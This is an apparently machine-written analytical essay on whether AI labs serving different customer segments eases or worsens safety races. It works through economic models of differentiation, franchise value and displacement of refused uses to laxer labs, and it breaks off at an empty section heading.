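# Does market segmentation among AI labs soften or worsen safety races?

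## What it means for AI labs to divide the market, and two opposite predictions

A market is segmented when customer groups with different needs each buy mainly from a different supplier. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, have partly divided their market this way. Some earn their money mainly from businesses, others from consumers, governments or people who download a model and run it themselves. One prediction is that this makes AI safer, because labs that no longer compete for the same customers have less reason to cut corners. The opposite prediction is that customers with a risky use will always find a lab willing to supply them, so one lab's caution achieves little.

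### Basic terms

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells mostly to businesses, while OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented this as a relief from competition, saying the company did not need to "monetize a billion free users" in a "death race" with another large company. *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, the issue of the newsletter Sources that reported the remark, added that OpenAI and Google were both pursuing Anthropic's business customers. A market can be more or less segmented, and a lab can lose a segment it now holds.

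Economists distinguish two ways products can differ. Under horizontal differentiation, products differ in ways that some buyers like and others do not, so at equal prices buyers split between them. For example, a company that wants its data to stay on its own machines prefers a downloadable model, while a company with no engineers to run a model prefers a hosted service. Under vertical differentiation, products differ in a quality that all buyers want more of but value by different amounts. For example, all buyers want a coding assistant that makes fewer mistakes, but a software firm will pay far more for one than a student will.

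Safety can be a vertical or a horizontal quality. Reliability is vertical. A limit on use is closer to horizontal, since a rule against helping with weapons design makes a model worse for an arms manufacturer but not for a hospital.

In a safety race, each lab spends less on safety, or releases sooner, because it fears losing to rivals. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gives an example from February 2026, when Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for such risks, explains the change. The previous policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The new one separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out alone from more ambitious recommendations for the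 whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet, so its reason for the change is an expected loss, which it describes as a loss to society as well as to itself.

### Competitive pressure as a slope

In the essay *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe (2020) argued that developers who believe they are in an intense winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners. In a discussion of the essay, Dafoe defined competitive pressure more exactly as the slope of the curve relating a competitor's probability of winning to its investment in winning, with the rival's investment held fixed. When the slope is steep, a little more effort makes winning much more likely, so competitors move money and time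 from safety testing into the race. As pressure rises, Dafoe expects some competitors to drop out and the rest to invest more in winning and less in other goods.

The slope is flat in a lottery, where effort changes nothing. It is also flat when one side is so far ahead or behind that more effort would make no difference. A standard formula from the economics of contests reproduces both cases. Suppose that lab A invests x, that its rival invests y, and that A starts with a lead of a. A's probability of winning is

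p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x + a − y)))

where k is the weight of investment as against luck. The slope of p with respect to x is k × p × (1 − p). When the two labs are level, p is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25k. When A has a 90 percent chance of winning, the slope is 0.09k, and at 99 percent it is about 0.01k, roughly one twenty-fifth of its value in the even contest. The laggard, with its 1 percent chance, faces the same nearly flat slope. In a pure lottery k is zero, and so is the slope.

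A lab that moves a dollar from safety to winning gains this slope times the value of the prize, so even a gentle slope can create strong pressure if the prize is enormous. Distance between rivals does not guarantee restraint either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states racing for a technology that is dangerous to deploy early. The laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader, as long as it is not very capable or the two are only moderately hostile. This result does not cover a capable laggard in a very hostile rivalry.

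### The softening prediction

Segmentation can reduce the number of customers a lab gains by moving faster. If hospitals strongly prefer lab A and game studios strongly prefer lab B, neither lab wins many of the other's customers by releasing a month early, so each gains less by skipping a month of tests. Each may also face fewer serious rivals within its own segment. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which every additional firm leads the others to put a larger share of their resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. But that model concerns a race with enormous rewards for being first, and ordinary sales to hospitals may not be such a race.

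In 2026, Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk management, gave a different reason for the prediction. Murray argued that AI products have been uniform, and that differentiation would let buyers choose suppliers based on safety, so labs could win business by being careful. Murray also acknowledged that differentiation may raise risk at first. This could happen because a lab can drop a restriction overnight, while buyers may need years to learn which suppliers are careful. Until they do, the careless lab keeps the savings.

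Some labs have hoped for the same thing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. But by the time of that essay, in September, Amodei had concluded that investing in risk prevention was not enough and that labs also had to slow the improvement of their models.

The argument from the slope depends on customers staying with their supplier and ignoring small differences elsewhere, which lowers competitive pressure. Murray's argument instead depends on customers comparing suppliers on safety and leaving the careless ones. If every hospital buys from lab A by habit, lab A faces little competitive pressure, but it would also lose little business there if its safety slipped. The softening prediction is strongest when buyers rarely switch for a slightly faster release but do switch after a serious failure.

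### The displacement prediction

Displacement happens when a lab turns down a customer or a use and the customer goes to the least constrained supplier, meaning the one that places the fewest limits on that use. The least constrained supplier can differ from use to use, since a lab that is strict about weapons may be lax about surveillance.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that a provider of AI services can act against hacking by rejecting clients, refusing requests and keeping logs for investigators, but that its influence is limited if users can turn to less scrupulous providers, such as hosts in an adversary nation or firms with more permissive policies. Governments can also switch providers. In February 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to abandon its limits and threatened to turn to Google, OpenAI or xAI instead, according to Just Security's *Big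 Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*.

How much harm a refusal prevents depends on the displacement share, the fraction of refused uses that go ahead with another supplier. In an invented case, a lab refuses 100 uses, each of which would have done one unit of harm. If 60 of them go ahead elsewhere and do the same harm, the refusal prevents 40 units. If the second supplier watches its customers less closely, so that each use does twice the harm, those 60 uses do 120 units of harm, 20 more than if the lab had accepted all 100. If no other supplier can do the job, the refusal prevents all 100 units.

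The refusing lab also loses revenue, and may relax its own limits to win it back. An article in the Miami Herald described this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice for itself leaves both worse off. If Anthropic keeps its safety provisions and OpenAI drops its own, OpenAI gets the contracts, and because neither can be sure what the other will do, both have reason to drop them. Security Boulevard's *AI governance by terms of service is not governance at all* (2026) extends the point to all voluntary standards, and predicts that competition will push companies toward the least restrictive terms. This reasoning assumes that a lab gains more business than it loses by relaxing its limits, which could easily be false for a lab whose main customers are cautious businesses.

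Segmentation matters to displacement because it removes this check from some suppliers. A lab that serves everybody risks losing its cautious customers when it takes on a notorious one, but a specialist in customers who want few limits has no cautious customers to lose. But the specialist may be a poor substitute. If its model is much weaker at the task, many uses that other labs refuse will fail or never start. Rival suppliers may also agree on a few prohibitions, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that even adversary nations might jointly restrict terrorist users. Once a capable model is free to download, though, users can run it without any supplier's permission.

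### Customers and capabilities, buyers and bystanders

Both predictions concern the contest for customers. The capability race, the contest to build the most capable general model first, can continue without slowing while customers sort themselves into segments. In February 2026, a month after the remark about free users, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Its business clientele had evidently not relieved that pressure. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the comment alongside the release of a new model by one of the four largest labs every couple of months, and Amodei's earlier warning that Anthropic would "lose and stop existing as a company" if it sat out. The interview does not cleanly separate the two contests, because Amodei also spoke of keeping up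 tenfold yearly revenue growth, which depends on customers.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* cites statements that bear more directly on the capability race. In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, each said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their condition was about what rivals build, regardless of who those rivals sell to. A lab can stop alone for a while. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a lab gives up much less in a short halt after a shock than in a lasting slowdown, so the halt shows little about whether a lab would accept a lasting slowdown.

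The two contests stay connected because a lab can adapt one general model to many kinds of customer, so a lead in capability helps it in every segment. This may change. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures for the AI market and leaves open which will happen. They differ in how much capital a new entrant needs and in whether models become interchangeable. In one, many specialised frontiers replace the single general one, so the capability race would divide along with the customers. In another, each new generation of models needs more computing power, data and capital than the last, and the largest technology companies dominate.

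It also matters who suffers when safety fails. Buyer-visible safety is safety that the paying customer notices and values, such as reliability or data protection. OpenAI and Anthropic already compete on it. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, describes their dispute over "zero data retention", a promise not to store what customers send. External harm is harm to people other than the system's buyer and maker. For example, the victims of a cyberattack planned with an AI model had no part in the sale and could not have paid for a safer product.

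*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models safety failures whose costs fall on the buyer. In the model, one lab sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Each firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, b is the cost that training can remove, and β measures how quickly training removes it. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The lab may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Tsoy analyses only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

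When an accident harms outsiders, the developer does not bear the loss that would otherwise lead it to invest in safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Murray's buyers, who choose on safety, would mostly look for safety that protects themselves, unless the law or their own reputation made them answer for harm to others. Meanwhile, the public remains exposed to every developer at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that when many companies can build powerful AI, how far a system can be used in a cyberattack or to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards.

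People disagree about how much of the problem external harm explains. One reader of Dafoe's essay objected that people pay extra for safe cars and baby products, and that competition lowers safety too far only when third parties bear the risk. Dafoe agreed that such harm can make a race much worse, but argued that competitors can put too much into winning even when they endanger only themselves, because anything that raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's. Dafoe proposed using "safety" to mean only the part that competition neglects, excluding anything that also improves performance.

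### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can show which assumptions lead to softening and which to displacement, though not whether labs fit those assumptions. Experiments can show how people respond when a rival cuts corners, but the players are usually volunteers with small sums at stake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the application of models and experiments to real development depends on the conditions they represent. Regulated industries provide evidence from real firms, with long records of accidents and refused customers, but those firms operate under inspectors and liability rules that may have no close match in AI. Measurements of the AI market can show how far the labs' customers overlap, but reveal little about spending on safety. Cases in which a lab refused a use are the most relevant evidence, but there are few of them, and nobody can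 observe what the same customer would have done had the lab agreed.

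## Theory: when serving different customers weakens the pressure to cut safety

The prediction that segmentation softens safety races assumes that labs will keep serving different customers. Economists have disagreed since 1929 about whether competing firms want to differentiate themselves, and the answer depends largely on how they compete on price.

### Whether firms choose to differ

Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, modeled two sellers of the same good on a line, such as a town's main street, with buyers spread evenly along it. Each buyer purchases one unit and pays the seller's price plus a cost c per unit of distance to carry it home. Because buyers won't travel far to save a little money, each seller can raise its price slightly without losing all its customers. Both sellers' profits rise in proportion to c, and Hotelling remarked that the merchants would gain from worse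 roads.

Distance on the line can represent any difference in taste. Hotelling's example was two cider merchants side by side, one selling a sweeter cider than the other, to buyers who vary in how sour they like it. For AI labs, the line could run from buyers who want a hosted assistant to buyers who want to run a model on their own machines.

Hotelling concluded that the two sellers would move close together. A seller who moves toward the other keeps all the buyers behind it and gains some of those in between, so each has a reason to move closer. Hotelling saw the resulting "excessive sameness" in furniture, churches and political parties. If the argument were right, labs would drift toward the same product and segmentation would gradually disappear on its own.

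Fifty years later, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, found an error in Hotelling's argument. When the sellers are close together, either one can take the whole market by cutting its price slightly below the other's, so no pair of prices is stable. For sellers at equal distances from the centre, stable prices exist only if both stay in the outer quarters of the line. The argument that sellers will move together therefore fails, because it relies on stable prices that stop existing before the sellers meet.

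d'Aspremont and colleagues then changed one assumption, making the cost of transport rise with the square of the distance. Stable prices now exist wherever the sellers stand, and each seller earns more by moving as far from the other as it can. Take a line of length 1, with c equal to 1 and no production costs. Sellers at opposite ends each charge 1, serve half the buyers and earn 0.5. If one of them moves to the middle, it serves 58 percent of the buyers, but its rival responds with a lower price and its own price falls to 0.58. It now earns only 0.34. The seller has gained customers and lost money, because the two are now fighting over price.

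The paper ends by suggesting that a few large sellers should gain by dividing a market into submarkets, each with some degree of monopoly. But Bester, de Palma and colleagues (1991) point out in *The Missing Equilibria in Hotelling's Location Game* that the sellers must somehow coordinate who takes which end. If they choose independently, they can fail to end up far apart. *The Max-Min Principle of Product Differentiation* also notes that economists had settled the question only for products that differ in a single respect, while most goods have many attributes. Two labs might well court different customers and still offer nearly the same coding ability.

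*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies differentiation among AI products directly. In its game, several platforms each choose one generative model to offer. Each user goes to the platform whose model scores highest for their type, and tied platforms split those users equally. A platform's payoff is the share of users it attracts multiplied by the score those users give its model. Wei, Shi and Zhang look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no platform would gain by changing only its own model.

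In one of the paper's examples, two platforms compete for users, half of them type A and half type B. Model 1 scores 0.90 with type A and 0.35 with type B. Model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80, which is much better on average. If both platforms offer model 2, each has a payoff of 0.41. A platform that switches to model 1 loses all the B users but gains all the A users, which raises its payoff to 0.45. The platforms therefore settle on different models. When one model is better for both types, both platforms choose it.

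A shift in the mix of users can end such a split. With the same scores, if type A grows from 50 to about 58 percent of users, the platform serving type B does better by switching to model 1 as well, which leaves B users with only a model that scores 0.35 for them. A new model can also end the split. In another example from Wei and colleagues, both platforms switch to a newly added third model, and average quality for users falls from 0.85 to 0.84. In their simulations with image generators, adding a model that closely resembled the existing leader tended to make the platforms more alike, while adding a distinct one could make them more diverse. In some versions of the game, the platforms keep switching models in a cycle.

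A lab's hold on a segment may therefore last only until a general model serves that segment nearly as well. But Wei and colleagues leave out prices, and in the model of d'Aspremont and colleagues, sellers keep apart mainly to avoid a price war. Wei and colleagues also leave out any choice about safety.

### A two-lab model of safety and price

A model of how segmentation affects safety needs labs that choose both safety and price. *Can competition reduce quality?* (Brekke, Siciliani and Straume, 2016) models hospitals, nursing homes and schools that choose both quality and price. Replacing quality with safety gives a simple model of two labs.

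The labs sit at opposite ends of a line of length 1, and buyers are spread evenly along it. A buyer at distance x from lab 1 loses tx in value by using lab 1's product and t(1 − x) by using lab 2's, where t is the strength of buyers' tastes. When t is large, horizontal differentiation is strong, and buyers stay with the lab that suits them unless the other is much better or cheaper. Lab 1 offers safety s1 at price p1, and lab 2 offers s2 at p2. All buyers value a unit of safety at v, so s covers only safety that buyers can see, such as reliability. Safety level s costs a lab ks²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Serving one more customer costs nothing.

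Each lab chooses its safety level first and its price afterwards. This order fits AI fairly well, since a lab can change a price overnight but needs longer to train and test a safer model. The solution starts with the buyers' choices and works backwards.

1. The buyer who is indifferent between the labs sits at x = 1/2 + (v(s1 − s2) − p1 + p2)/(2t). Everyone closer to lab 1 buys from it, so x is also lab 1's share of the market.

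2. Lab 1 picks the price that maximises p1 times x, and lab 2 does the same for its own share. Solving the two conditions together gives p1 = t + v(s1 − s2)/3. If the labs are equally safe, both charge t.

3. Putting these prices back into the market share gives lab 1 a profit, before the cost of safety, of (t + v(s1 − s2)/3)²/(2t).

4. Lab 1 raises safety until the last unit adds as much profit as it costs. When the labs are equally safe, an extra unit adds v/3 in profit and costs ks. Both labs therefore choose s = v/(3k).

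Stronger segmentation, meaning a higher strength of tastes t, raises the labs' profits but does not change how safe their products are. If v is 3 and k is 4, both labs choose a safety level of 0.25, whatever the value of t. Before the cost of safety, each lab earns t/2, so doubling t from 1 to 2 doubles this profit from 0.5 to 1.

The reason is that stronger tastes make customers harder to win but more profitable in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Suppose lab 1 raises its safety by 0.01, which is worth 0.03 to each buyer. It can charge 0.01 more, which brings in 0.005 on half the market, whatever t is. It also wins customers from lab 2, gaining 0.5 percent of the market at a price of about 1 when t is 1, or 0.25 percent at a price of about 2 when t is 2. In both cases, the new customers bring in another 0.005.

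This goes against one part of the softening prediction. Segmentation reduces the number of customers a lab gains by improving its product, as predicted. But when the improvement is safety that buyers can see, each of those customers is worth more, so the lab has just as much reason to improve. The same would apply to speed or accuracy. A lab that wins few customers by releasing early still earns a larger margin on each, so having fewer customers who switch does not by itself make the lab more willing to delay a release.

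The order of decisions matters more than tastes do. If the labs chose safety and price at the same time, they would settle on v/(2k), or 0.375 in the example. They choose less when safety comes first because each lab expects its rival to answer a safer product with a lower price. As Brekke and colleagues explain, holding quality down avoids some of that price competition. The 0.375 level is also best for the buyers and labs combined, because raising both labs' safety by one unit is worth v to the buyers and costs 2ks, and these are equal at v/(2k). The labs therefore supply too little safety when they choose it first, even though their customers want it and pay for it.

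### Franchise value

So far we have assumed that a failure costs a lab only the sales it loses to a safer rival. In practice, an accident or scandal could end the business, and the lab would lose all its expected future profit, which economists call its franchise value. A firm with a higher franchise value has more to lose, so it should take fewer risks.

The idea is familiar from banking theory. In *Capital Requirements, Market Power and Risk-Taking in Banking*, Repullo models banks that can invest their depositors' money in either a prudent asset or a gamble. The banks are located around a circle and compete for nearby depositors, and a bank that becomes insolvent loses its licence to a newcomer, as Martinez-Miera (2025) explains in *Competition in Banking*. When competition makes margins thin, a licence is worth little, and Repullo shows that without regulation the only equilibrium is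 then one in which the banks gamble.

The two-lab model can include the same mechanism. Suppose that a lab with safety s has an accident with probability q(1 − s), and that the accident costs it D periods of future profit, each worth t/2. The expected loss is q(1 − s)Dt/2. An extra unit of safety now adds v/3 in sales, as before, and also avoids an expected loss of qDt/2. Both labs therefore choose

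s = (v/3 + qDt/2)/k

This time the formula includes t, and stronger tastes lead to more safety. The table keeps v at 3 and k at 4, and sets q at 0.1 and D at 10.

| Strength of tastes (t) | Profit per period, before safety costs | Safety without franchise value | Safety with franchise value | Chance of an accident with franchise value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 6.25% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5% |

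Without franchise value, the chance of an accident is 7.5 percent in both rows, so the gain from segmentation comes entirely from the lab's wish to stay in business rather than from calmer competition for customers. The formula measures lost profit before subtracting the cost of safety. Subtracting that cost lowers the two safety levels to about 0.32 and 0.41, but safety still rises with t.

How much this matters for real labs depends on D, and nobody knows its value. If a scandal costs a lab one period of profit instead of ten, safety is 0.26 when t is 1 and 0.28 when t is 2, so segmentation makes almost no difference. D would be small if customers forgave accidents quickly, if a government rescued the lab, or if nobody could trace the harm to its model. It would also be small if the lab expected to lose its customers soon anyway to a rival with a better model. A lab in a fierce capability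 race may therefore place little value on its profits five years from now, even if its segment is comfortable today.

Accidents may also hurt the whole industry. If a disaster at one lab led to a ban on all of them, each lab's future would depend partly on how careful its rivals were. A lab's own safety measures would then protect less of its franchise value, so it would have less reason to pay for them.

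### External harm and other assumptions

Neither formula includes harm to outsiders. Suppose each unit of safety also spares outsiders harm worth h per customer served. Ignoring franchise value, the best safety level for everyone combined is then (v + h)/(2k). If h is 3, the same as v, that level is 0.75. The labs still choose 0.25, however large h is.

Franchise value gives outsiders some protection, but only against accidents that would also ruin the lab. A laboratory leak caused by bad AI advice might put the model's developer out of business, but a long series of small frauds would not if none were traced to a particular model. Courts and regulators can make a lab take harm to outsiders into account by making such harm more likely to put it out of business, or by fining it for each case.

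The model makes several simplifying assumptions. There are two identical labs, and every buyer purchases exactly one unit and can judge safety perfectly beforehand. Safety does not make an AI model less useful, and a lab gains nothing if its rival fails. With v and k as above and no franchise value, the equilibrium also fails to hold when t is below one third, because customers then switch so easily that a lab would gain by tripling its safety and taking the whole market. Studying labs that choose different levels of safety, and customers who prefer the less careful one, requires a different model.

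Segmentation has a different effect if the price is fixed, because stronger tastes then make products less safe. With a fixed margin of 1 per customer, the labs choose s = v/(2tk), which is 0.375 when t is 1 and about 0.19 when t is 2. Stronger tastes still make customers harder to win, but they no longer raise the profit on each one. This case could apply to a free chatbot that earns a set amount of advertising revenue per user. Brekke and colleagues reach the same conclusion for hospitals whose prices a regulator fixes.

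Safety also falls as the number of labs rises. Brekke and colleagues place n providers around a circle and find that, when price and quality are chosen together, profit-seeking providers stop improving quality once its marginal cost reaches v/n. In the example, the safety level is 0.375 with two labs and about 0.19 with four. A lab pays for safety research once, however many customers it has, so a lab with a smaller market share earns less from the same work. If segmentation allows more specialist labs to survive, it could therefore reduce safety even as it raises the profits of any two neighbouring labs.

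A lab that cares about safety for its own sake spends more on it than would maximise profit. Brekke and colleagues assume that a lost dollar matters more to such a provider when its profits are low, so when fiercer competition forces prices down, the provider cuts quality to recover some of the money. Segmentation would help a lab of this kind, because higher margins would pay for safety work that customers do not reward. It would also help outsiders if protecting them is part of the lab's mission. The assumption about profits fits small firms with one owner best, though Brekke and colleagues argue that it can also hold for large firms that find outside money expensive. It may fit less well for a lab that can easily raise billions from investors.

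Segmentation could instead make products less safe if an extra dollar matters less to buyers the more money they have. *Price and quality in spatial competition* shows that, under this assumption, weaker preferences for particular products always lead to higher quality. Falling prices leave buyers better off and less sensitive to price, which limits how far prices fall. The effect is probably small for AI, because it depends on the price taking up a noticeable part of the buyer's income.

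### Several firms that share one lab's model

Many of a lab's customers are firms that build their own products on its AI model and compete with one another. Tsoy's theoretical model, which features travel agencies and their chatbots, shows how differentiation among such firms affects safety. In it, the lab first invests in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can then add its own safety training before deciding how much to produce.

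Differentiation enters through a number γ, which measures how easily one firm's product can replace another's. At 0 the products do not compete at all, and at 1 they are identical. Tsoy finds that as γ rises, the level of safety that firms aim for first falls and then rises. A firm's reason to invest depends on how much profit it gains from a small reduction in its costs, since safer chatbots mean fewer costly accidents. With two firms, this gain is proportional to

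4 / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ)²)

With two firms, the gain from lowering unit cost is 0.50 when the products do not compete, 0.42 when γ is 2/3, and 0.44 when they are almost identical. As products become more alike and γ rises, each firm sells less, so it saves less in total from a given cut in unit cost. But a firm with lower costs also takes more sales from its rivals, and with two firms this second effect is stronger once γ passes 2/3. With more firms, the turning point moves closer to 1. With ten firms, the gain falls from 0.50 to 0.16 as γ reaches about 0.9, then barely recovers.

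In Tsoy's model, serving distinct customers tends to raise safety investment because firms that stop competing sell more in total, and a larger business has more reason to avoid accidents. However, two firms with near-identical products would at first invest slightly less as they moved apart. In the two-lab model, serving distinct customers has no effect on safety investment because total sales are fixed.

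This is consistent with Tsoy's finding that competing firms invest more than would maximise their joint profit. When γ is 2/3, two firms maximising joint profit would value the same cost reduction at 0.28, compared with 0.42 for firms acting separately. The joint value is lower because part of each firm's gain is its rival's loss, and the two cancel out in joint profit. Closer competition lowers both values at first, but lowers the joint one faster.

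The lab's own safety training improves the model for every firm at once, so the lab has more reason to invest in it when it has more customers. But the lab negotiates with each firm separately and keeps only part of what its work is worth to them. The firms might all be better off if they paid the lab to do more, but no single negotiation can bring that about. The lab also invests more under a flat subscription than when it charges per unit of use, because per-unit charges discourage the firms from producing.

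Tsoy also sketches a market with several labs. If firms find it costly to switch, a rival lab gives them a better alternative in negotiations, so the fees fall, but investment in safety stays the same. As in the two-lab model, competition changes labs' profits but not the safety buyers can see. A firm that instead runs a freely downloadable model usually has less total safety, because it relies only on its own training.

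If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the lab, the lab charges higher fees and investment does not change. New penalties can raise investment if safety work can prevent most of the accidents they cover. Otherwise, they mainly reduce profits and give the firms and the lab less reason to invest.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its structure would not suit them. In the model, accidents increase in proportion to use, each adds a modest cost, and more training data reduces them at a predictable rate. These assumptions fit bad legal advice from a chatbot reasonably well, but not a single accident that closes a firm or kills people who never used the product. Because no accident in the model can close a firm, franchise value has no role in it. Tsoy also assumes that the competing firms are alike in their costs, and cautions that this may not hold in industries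 with substantial horizontal differentiation.

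## Theory: when a gap in safety standards moves risky uses to the laxer lab

In the two-lab model, all buyers value safety equally and both labs end up equally safe. If some buyers will pay more for safety than others, labs can earn more by offering different levels of it. The laxer lab can then serve customers the careful one turns away.

### Why labs might choose different levels of safety

Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, modeled firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose the quality of their product, and finally set a price. All buyers prefer higher quality, but richer ones will pay more for it. Quality costs nothing in their model, but if two firms both offered the best possible product, they would start a price war, as in the model of d'Aspremont and colleagues, and neither would make any money. One firm therefore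 offers the best quality, the other deliberately offers something worse, and both earn a profit.

Ellison's *Static Competition* gives exact prices for a textbook version of this duopoly. Suppose a careful lab and a laxer lab differ only in the safety that buyers can see, by a gap of g. Each buyer would pay some amount θ per unit of safety, and θ is spread evenly across buyers from 0.5 to 1.5. Both labs pay the same cost to serve a customer.

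1. If the careful lab charges p1 and the laxer lab p2, the buyer who is indifferent between them has a valuation of (p1 − p2)/g. Everyone with a higher valuation buys from the careful lab.

2. Each lab chooses the price that maximises its margin times its number of customers. Solving the two conditions together gives prices above cost of 5g/6 for the careful lab and g/6 for the laxer one.

3. The indifferent buyer then has a valuation of 2/3, so the careful lab serves five sixths of the market and the laxer lab one sixth.

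4. Multiplying margins by market shares gives profits of 25g/36 and g/36.

Both labs gain from a wider gap, g. If g doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, their margins double from 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.5 and 0.1, and no customer changes supplier. The laxer lab can charge more for a worse product because its rival's price has risen even further.

How much the laxer lab would lower its safety depends on what else customers get from its product. If they value only safety and serving them costs nothing, the lab's most profitable safety level is a quarter of its rival's. Below that, it would have to cut its price to keep the customers who care least about safety. If everyone would buy the product for its other qualities, the lab's profit keeps rising as it lowers safety to zero. More safety would cost the lab nothing in this model, but it would make the lab's product more similar to a stronger competitor's.

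Labs in this market are under less pressure to drop their limits than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab drops them for fear that the other will. If the careful lab copied the laxer one, it would start a price war and lose most of its profit. But the laxer lab's position is just as secure, and people outside the market gain nothing from the labs' higher margins.

Shaked and Sutton show that three or more firms would all choose the highest quality and make no profit, so only two firms enter if entry costs anything. Their proof requires the richest buyer's income to be between two and four times the poorest buyer's. A wider range of incomes leaves room for more firms, but Shaked and Sutton could not establish whether those firms would still choose different qualities. They also do not determine which firm ends up with the better product.

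### When some buyers want fewer limits

So far the laxer lab has attracted customers only by being cheap, but some customers would pay to avoid limits on use. For example, a security researcher or a criminal may want a model that will write attack code.

To see the effect, let g be the gap in the strictness of the two labs' limits, and lower every buyer's valuation by 0.75. Valuations now run from −0.25 to 0.75, so a quarter of buyers prefer the laxer lab even at equal prices. Assume that the product is useful enough for everyone to buy it from one lab or the other. The same calculation then gives these results:

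| | All buyers want more safety | A quarter of buyers want fewer limits |
|---|---|---|
| Careful lab's margin | 0.83g | 0.58g |
| Laxer lab's margin | 0.17g | 0.42g |
| Laxer lab's market share | 17% | 42% |
| Careful lab's profit | 0.69g | 0.34g |
| Laxer lab's profit | 0.03g | 0.17g |

The laxer lab's profit is more than six times higher than the careful lab's. It serves all the buyers who dislike limits, along with some who mildly favour them but prefer its lower price. Both labs still gain from a wider gap in safety standards, so the careful lab has no reason to lower its own to match its rival's.

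In the model, the security researcher and the criminal are the same kind of customer. Both go to the laxer lab, and the harm they do to others affects neither the lab's price nor its profit. The effect on outsiders depends on how much harm these customers do there compared with what they would have done at the careful lab.

### When refusing a use lowers total harm

Suppose that a use would do harm a if the careful lab served it. If the lab refuses, a share d of such uses moves to the laxer lab, where each does harm b. Serving the use leads to harm a, and refusing it leads on average to harm d × b. Refusal therefore lowers total harm only if

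d < a/b

The displacement share, d, is the fraction of refused uses that move to the laxer lab. If that lab has weaker safeguards and each use does 1.5 times the harm there, refusal reduces total harm as long as d is below two thirds. If the laxer lab has a weaker model and each use does only half the harm, refusal always helps, because total harm would fall by half even if every use moved.

| Harm per use at the laxer lab | Refusal lowers total harm if | Harm remaining out of 100 units if half the uses move |
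|---|---|---|
| 0.5a | always | 25 |
| a | fewer than all uses move | 50 |
| 1.5a | fewer than two thirds move | 75 |
| 3a | fewer than one third move | 150 |

A laxer lab can also have a weaker model. If each successful attack using that model does half the damage, but three times as many attackers succeed because nobody is monitoring them, b is again 1.5a.

The displacement share in the rule should be weighted by harm rather than by number of customers, because the most dangerous customers may be the most determined to find another lab. Suppose a lab refuses 100 customers, of whom 90 would each have done one unit of harm and 10 would each have done 20, for a total of 290. If only the 10 dangerous customers move to the laxer lab, they make up 10 percent of the customers but 69 percent of the harm. With b at 1.5a, they do 300 units of harm there, slightly more than all 100 would have done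 at the first lab.

The rule also leaves out delay. A refused customer may need months to find another supplier and rebuild its system, and it does no harm in that time. If the move takes up a quarter of the period that matters, harm at the laxer lab falls by a quarter, and the break-even share for b = 1.5a rises from 67 to 89 percent. Delay reduces harm further if potential victims use the time to fix their defences.

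Monitoring, by contrast, reduces the net harm from serving a suspicious customer. The lab can watch what the customer does, warn possible victims and learn to recognise similar attempts, none of which it can do after refusing. If what it learns prevents harm elsewhere equal to 0.3a, the net harm from serving the customer is 0.7a, and the break-even share for b = 1.5a falls to 47 percent.

Refused customers who switch to the laxer lab also help it grow. Their fees pay for computing power and staff that can improve its model, and other users may later do more harm with the better model. Suppose each displaced use adds 0.7a of future harm. Then even if the laxer lab's model is weak and b is 0.5a, each displaced use causes 1.2a of harm in total, and refusal reduces harm only if fewer than 83 percent of the uses move. This effect is probably small for a single customer and much larger for a government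 contract that could support the lab for years.

Few of these quantities are known for AI. Studies of regulated industries have measured some displacement shares, but b is harder to estimate because it requires knowing how the same customer would have behaved with each of two suppliers.

### Why new labs may offer less safety

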